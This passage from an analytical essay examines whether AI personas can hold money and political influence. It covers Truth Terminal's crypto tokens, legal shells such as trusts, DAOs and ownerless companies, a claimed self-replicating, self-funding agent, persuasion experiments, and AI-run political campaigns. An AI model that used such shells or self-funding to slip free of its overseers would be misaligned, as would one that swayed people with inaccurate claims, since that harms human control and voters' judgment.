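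This is the best evidence that a persona's popularity can pay for its upkeep. But people negotiated the sale, and they spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT. That was a poor investment, as GOAT's market value fell from $510 million in December 2024 to $14.1 million in October 2026, 99% below its peak, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*.

After the January sale, Truth Terminal still held about 5.1 million Fartcoin and 0.5% of all GOAT. If the foundation has kept both, the GOAT is now worth about $71,000. The Fartcoin would be worth about $393,000 at the price of $0.077 in Solana Compass' *Fartcoin (Fartcoin) Coin Price*, which lists a market value of $77 million but only $2.3 million of liquidity. If that liquidity were one simple pool, half tokens and half dollars, selling the 5.1 million tokens would raise about $294,000. The two holdings, once worth well over $7 million, might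 therefore raise about $360,000 now. This excludes the bitcoin, the proceeds of the sale and several hundred other tokens, most of which are probably worthless.

Truth Terminal lost most of its paper fortune by holding the tokens, but selling them all at the peak would have been almost impossible. Buyers valued the tokens partly because the bot seemed to believe in them, and they would have taken a large sale as a sign that it didn't. In Paul Christiano's terms, this wealth was much less flexible than money, since its holder could use only a small part of it without destroying the value of the rest.

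The market in GOAT did escape Ayrey's control. He could have stopped the bot from posting, but he couldn't withdraw a token that a stranger had issued, or give late buyers their money back. People were still trading $1.29 million of it a day in October 2026. The persona's owner can't end this market, which began partly with text that no person had composed. But it gave Truth Terminal little power. Ayrey told Agnew that people were making a lot of money from "what is basically — a baby". The gains went to traders who sold in time, mostly at the expense of other traders.

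### Legal shells for an AI's money

Courts don't recognise an AI as the owner of anything. A program that held the private key to a crypto wallet would control the money in practice, but couldn't sue if a thief copied the key. A persona's supporters therefore need a shell, a legal arrangement that can own money and use it for the persona. Four kinds are possible, at least in theory.

| Shell | Legal owner of the money | Who could still stop a payment |
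|---|---|---|
| Trust | The trustee | The trustee, or a court that replaces the trustee |
| Foundation | The foundation itself | Its board, and whoever can appoint the board |
| Token-holder organisation | The organisation, if it has registered | A majority of the votes, or the people who hold the wallet's keys |
| Company without members | The company | Whoever runs the program that makes its decisions, or a court |

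A trustee must manage money for someone else's benefit, and that person can normally sue if the trustee cheats, but an AI can't. Some American states allow trusts that serve a purpose or look after a pet, with a human appointed to enforce the terms, and a lawyer could try to use one of these for a chatbot. The maker would lose control of the money only if the trustee and the enforcer were really independent of him.

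Truth Terminal's supporters chose a foundation, which MDZ names as the non-profit Truth Collective. A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can sell it for personal gain, and its charter can oblige the board to pursue the persona's goals. But those goals are hard to determine. If the board infers them from the bot's posts, and Ayrey selects the posts, he can influence the spending even without a seat on the board. Anyone who filters a persona's output would have similar influence over any legal entity that takes instructions from that persona.

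When money belongs to a non-profit, the law holds the board responsible for it. MDZ therefore overstates the problem when it calls Truth Terminal a legal prisoner on the grounds that no legal system has a way to deal with an AI that wants to be free.

A DAO is an organisation of token holders in which a blockchain program can automatically carry out members' votes on spending. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. Members of an unregistered DAO risk personal liability for its debts, because American courts have been willing to treat DAOs as partnerships or associations. Voting power usually depends on how many tokens a member owns, so a few large holders may decide everything. They would also want the persona to promote the token. A DAO might protect Truth Terminal's money from Ayrey, but it would put speculators in control of that money.

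The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed the most radical shell, a company with no human members. He has argued since 2014 that American law already permits one. A person would form a limited liability company with herself as its only member. She would then adopt an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a program decides, transfer the money to the company, and resign. The company could still own property and sign contracts, and the program would in effect exercise those rights. Bayern has also suggested using two companies that own each other, so that each has a member without needing a human one.

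Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for some period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this rule in some states. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, reply that legislators didn't intend to allow permanently ownerless companies, and that courts are unlikely to read the statutes as allowing them. The critics seem more likely to win in court, and even if they lost, a legislature could close the loophole. Banks might also refuse to open an account for a company with no people behind it, though that matters less if the company holds only cryptocurrency.

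Even a perfect shell would protect only the money. Sigil Wen, a developer, has since claimed to have built an AI that improves itself, copies itself and pays for its own existence without human help, using Coinbase's payment system x402. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that increasing the distance between humans and AIs is bad for the world, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* He also pointed out that such "sovereign" agents depend on models run by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

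A wallet therefore frees a persona from at most one of the four layers of control, the payment channel. If Anthropic cut off an agent that ran on Claude, the agent's savings couldn't buy the same model from anyone else. Truth Terminal is less exposed because it runs on a version of Llama, and Meta can't recall the weights it has released. But somebody has to keep that specially trained version and rent servers to run it, and the foundation's money can't keep Truth Terminal running unless that person is willing to continue.

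## Whether a following becomes votes or political pressure

Truth Terminal's tokens could pay for servers and grants, while a persona's followers can vote, sign petitions, donate and write to legislators without the persona paying for any of it. A following has political power if the persona changes what its followers think, they act on their new opinions, and enough of them act to alter an election or a policy. The first step doesn't guarantee the others, since someone can change her mind about the minimum wage and still not vote.

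### Five creators before an election

The best baseline is a study of human creators, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 in August 2024 and asked most of them to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube until late December, a period that included the presidential election.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of creator. One group got creators who covered politics from a progressive and often partisan position. Another got creators who mostly made videos about subjects like food, fashion or celebrities but occasionally discussed a policy issue such as health costs. Most of these policy videos came out of the Better Internet Initiative, a programme that pays creators to explain policy. Some of the researchers belong to it, though they had no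 access to the data. A placebo group got creators who almost never mentioned politics. An algorithm chose the five creators who best suited each person's tastes.

Some participants received only the recommendations, and others also got a dollar for each account they followed. A third group could earn $20 in each of nine fortnightly quizzes about the videos. The quizzes had by far the largest effect on viewing, so the main results concern the people who took part in them. These participants watched roughly 11 to 15 videos by each creator.

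| Outcome | Effect of following progressive creators |
|---|---|
| Views on policy | About 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the placebo group |
| Donations | About 10 percentage points more to liberal causes over conservative ones |
| Vote choice | Several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris, for those who followed the political creators |
| Registration, turnout, protest | No detectable effect |

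A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th. That is small, but Chmel and colleagues note that it exceeds what campaign outreach and partisan media usually achieve. Part of the gap came from the placebo group moving to the right, probably because its members also spent more time on social media while conservative content was doing well there.

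The bond with the creator seems to have helped persuade participants, since persuasion was greatest among those who felt most connected to their creators and trusted them most. The mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as the political ones did, with far fewer political videos (about 23 each during the study, compared with about 148, based on the researchers' counts). Participants also rated the apolitical creators as more trustworthy. People who received similar messages by text and email generally changed their views less, though a text message also takes less attention than a video.

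These results don't prove that the bond caused the persuasion, because the researchers could assign people to creators but couldn't control how attached they felt. People may instead feel closer to a creator because they have come to agree with her. Chmel and colleagues think they may have underestimated creators' influence, since people who choose a creator should be more attached than people who are paid to follow one. But people who choose a creator may already share her politics, which would leave her fewer opinions to change.

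Fans may even resent an influencer's turn to politics. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York of long-time, frequent commenters on certain influencers' Instagram posts. When those influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict, these followers disengaged. An owner who uses a well-loved persona to campaign may therefore lose some of the affection that made the persona useful.

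### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

An AI may need less than four months to change somebody's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

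The table shows that the human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The last column gives how many points larger the AI's effect was than theirs.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 5.9 |
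| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Their own choice of topics, eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its average reply was 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was (R² = 0.89). Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

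In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

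### Whether a persuasive AI still needs followers

A loyal following looks much less necessary than it used to for changing someone's mind once. The AI in these experiments had no name, face or history with anyone, yet it was more persuasive than professional persuaders. A political campaign that could get such a system into conversation with undecided voters in the last week before an election would have little need for a character with devoted fans.

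Getting people into the conversation is the difficult part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour and acknowledge that a long, attentive exchange is hard to reproduce without payment. They also note that the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Users already give companion personas this attention without being paid, in some cases for more than an hour a day.

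A following also helps because persuasion fades. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months. If it shrank by the same percentage each month, it lost about 17% a month and halved in under four months. Two measurements can't show the shape of the decline, though, and most of it may have come in the first weeks. Either way, a persona needs people who keep coming back if its audience is to hold an opinion for years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or increase it.

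They also warn that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts. Sara Megan Kay's companion Jack is that kind of persuader. A trusted companion that could also produce 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour might be more persuasive than a friend or an anonymous chatbot. It might also annoy its user, since pressure made people more inclined to quit the app in the experiments on saying goodbye to companions.

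### From agreeing to acting

Two of the outcomes so far, the donations and the reported votes for Harris, were actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied action directly in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, which is a large effect.

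The same experiments produced no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. So we can't assume that an AI that is good at changing opinions will also be good at getting people to act, or that the people it persuades will be the ones who act. Presenting many facts helps to win arguments, but it may be the wrong way to prompt action. The later paper on expert persuaders cites this work as showing that information-dense conversations are less effective at moving people to political action.

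The petition result may differ from the American field experiment's because signing a petition takes much less effort than voting or protesting. In the field experiment, months of videos had no detectable effect on registration, turnout or protest. Someone who has just finished a chat can sign a petition with a few clicks, whereas voting may mean registering weeks ahead and queuing on a working day. Turnout in 2024 was also the second highest since the 1960s, so there were fewer people left to mobilise.

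Voting for a different candidate, by contrast, takes no extra effort from someone who was going to vote anyway. This may explain why the creators influenced reported vote choice but not turnout. A persona is probably most likely to affect political actions that its followers already intended to take.

### AI Steve and VIC

Two candidates in 2024 asked voters to put an AI in charge. One was AI Steve, a chatbot version of Steve Endacott, a businessman from Rochdale, which stood in Brighton Pavilion in the British general election. According to ITV News' *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024), the AI would talk to constituents around the clock and create policies, and Endacott would go to Parliament to carry them out. Euronews (2024) reported that Endacott also chaired Neural Voice, the company that powered the chatbot.

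AI Steve got 179 of 52,363 valid votes (0.3%) and finished last of eight candidates, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*. The Monster Raving Loony Party, a long-running joke party, got 257 votes, and 209 ballots were invalid.

VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, did slightly better in Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming. Victor Miller built it on OpenAI's technology and promised that as mayor he would act as its "meat avatar". Thier's *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (2024) reports that the pair received 327 of 11,036 votes, or 3%. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, won with 6,286, according to StateScoop.

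Neither AI was legally a candidate. The Laramie County Clerk (2024) declared that no AI was running for office, since Wyoming allows only qualified electors to stand, and that the ballot would carry Miller's own name. OpenAI tried to shut VIC down. If Miller had won, the company could have cut off the model that was supposed to run the city, which would have given it a kind of control over the mayor.

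These results show that very few voters wanted an AI in office in 2024. They are a poor test of what a devoted following could do, because AI Steve and VIC were novelties created for a campaign. Brighton voters had only a few weeks to get to know AI Steve, while Neuro-sama's fans had watched her for years. Some of the 506 people who voted for the two AI candidates may have done so because they liked the man behind the chatbot or found the idea funny.

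### Emily Hart's politics

Political influencers don't need to hold political beliefs themselves. The Indian Express' *AI MAGA influencer ‘Emily Hart’ earns thousands of dollars for Indian student*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, reports that a 22-year-old medical student in India used AI tools to create Emily Hart, a blonde nurse who supported Donald Trump, drank beer, went ice fishing and posed with guns. The student calls himself Sam to protect his future career.

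Sam's motive was money. He had already tried making YouTube videos and selling study notes, according to Ars Technica's *Indian med student rakes in thousands with AI-generated MAGA hottie* (2026). He then posted pictures of an AI-generated woman in a bikini and asked Google's chatbot Gemini how to attract more followers. Gemini suggested aiming at a niche such as conservative American men, especially older ones, who tend to be loyal and have money to spend. Sam gave Emily conservative opinions, including opposition to abortion and support for deporting illegal immigrants. He also tried a liberal version, but it didn't work, according to a social media post that The Indian Express reproduces.

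Sam said that Emily gained more than 10,000 Instagram followers within a month and that many of them paid for softcore pictures on Fanvue. He spent 30 to 50 minutes a day on her and earned a few thousand dollars a month. Instagram removed the account in February 2026 for fraudulent activity, but Sam said he would probably have stopped anyway.

He also claimed that each of her short videos had between 3 and 10 million views. If so, even the least popular had about 300 views for every follower she gained that month. Instagram's recommendations spread her message to far more people than her fans did. Nobody measured whether the videos changed any votes. The fans who paid were buying pictures and, like many of Jessica Foster's admirers, may not have known that the woman was artificial.

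Emily Hart was one of many such characters. The New York Times found at least 304 AI-generated pro-Trump accounts on TikTok alone between January and its report in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Some had more than 35,000 followers. Zuhair Lakhani, co-founder of an AI advertising company, estimated that each post probably cost $1 to $3.

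It is unclear who ran these accounts. TikTok called them spam from people chasing engagement and said there was no sign of a covert influence operation. But the newspaper found clusters of accounts with the same wording, sound effects and profile pictures, which suggests that some shared an operator. The operator could have been a political group or somebody like Sam with more time. The Straits Times' *Fervent and fake* (2026) reports that Trump himself posted a video in which a blonde AI avatar made unfounded corruption allegations against California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The message reached a large audience because a president shared it, whether or not the avatar had any fans.

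### How many votes a following could move

Suppose a persona has *F* followers, a share *v* of them will vote in a given election, and the persona persuades a share *p* of those voters to switch sides. That changes *Fvp* votes and, in a two-party race, shifts the margin by 2*Fvp*, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

An account with 35,000 followers might have *v* = 0.5, since many of its followers will be foreigners or non-voters. If *p* is 0.03, which is generous given how many videos Chmel and colleagues' participants had to watch, the account changes 525 votes. That moves the margin by 1,050 votes across the United States, or 21 per state if they are spread evenly. On the same assumptions, a persona with a million followers would move the margin by 600 votes per state, which would matter only in an extremely close race.

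For Emily Hart and similar accounts, *p* is probably near zero, because people who follow a pro-Trump model mostly support Trump already. Such an account could still help him by getting its followers to vote, but the field experiment found no effect on turnout. A persona with local fans who hold mixed political views would be more useful to a campaign, particularly if it rarely talked about politics.

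A popular chatbot may have more influence over votes than any of these characters. The Elon University survey implies that about 3% of internet-using adults have used a companion bot to explore who or what to vote for. If every answer favored the same side and changed one in ten of these people's votes, the margin would move by about 0.6 points. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by 1.5 points. However, chatbots don't all favor the same side, and people may ignore their answers.

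That influence would belong mainly to the developers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers of persuasive AI could help one side in a political contest by choosing which positions their models argue for, much as xAI did with Grok. Users' attachment would then increase the developer's political power.

There is little evidence on whether AI personas with followings have changed an election result. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) covers foreign influence campaigns, for which generative AI can produce more and better material. It is still unclear whether even these campaigns influence public opinion, let alone an election.

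### Followers as a lobby for AI

Followers could also put political pressure on governments on the AI's behalf, by demanding that the law protect it from deletion or give it rights. The potential lobby is large if Verasight's poll is right that about 17 million American adults have felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. The main petition to save GPT-4o has about one signature for every 700 of them. The comparison is rough, since most of the 17 million may never have cared about that particular model and some signatories were not American. But it suggests that few of the people who feel a bond with a chatbot have been willing to do even something as easy as signing a petition.

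People who are attached to an AI don't necessarily think it deserves rights. Many of the heavy users Manoli and colleagues studied saw no real human qualities in their chatbot, and some of the GPT-4o protesters who spoke of rights meant their own right to choose a model. Users of the spiral personas did call for rights for the AI, but mostly in their own forums.

A devoted user's interests could also conflict with the AI's. One of the bills of rights that spiral users circulated included a right to refuse, but Replika's users were outraged in 2023 because their companions began refusing them. If an AI companion could have wishes of its own, a law protecting them might let it end the relationship. Many people who would otherwise support the law might then oppose it.

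Small groups that care strongly about one issue often get their way when everybody else is indifferent, as farmers do with subsidies. People who use AI companions care intensely, but so do their opponents, who include parents, consumer groups such as Public Citizen and families who blame a chatbot for a relative's death. GPT-4o's supporters have also mostly pressured OpenAI and its investors, who can't change the law.

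So far, governments have shown more interest in limiting these relationships or ruling out rights for AI than in protecting either. China has limited the relationships, and in the United States, Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. A movement for AI rights in either state would first have to get that law repealed.

### Who benefited

The change in followers' opinions is the best supported of the three steps, with evidence from randomised experiments on both human creators and AI. The evidence on action is strong for petitions and small donations, but there is none for turnout. The last step, from action to a changed election or law, has the weakest support, since no AI persona's following is known to have changed either.

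| Case | Who directed it | Who benefited | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive creators, 2024 | The creators, with the Better Internet Initiative paying for some videos | Progressive causes and, slightly, Harris | Opinions and reported votes moved, turnout did not |
| AI Steve | Endacott | Probably Neural Voice, through publicity | 179 votes |
| VIC | Miller | Miller, who used the attention to launch a group called the Rational Governance Alliance | 327 votes |
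| Emily Hart | Sam | Sam, who earned a few thousand dollars a month | None measured |
| Pro-Trump accounts on TikTok | Unknown | Unknown operators, and possibly Trump | None measured |
| Campaign for GPT-4o | Users | Users, for six months | A concession from a company, no change in the law |

The campaign for GPT-4o comes closest to serving an AI's interests, if the model had any. Its supporters pressured the owner instead of carrying out the owner's plans, and some posted text the model had written. In the other cases with a known operator, a person chose the message and stood to gain from it.
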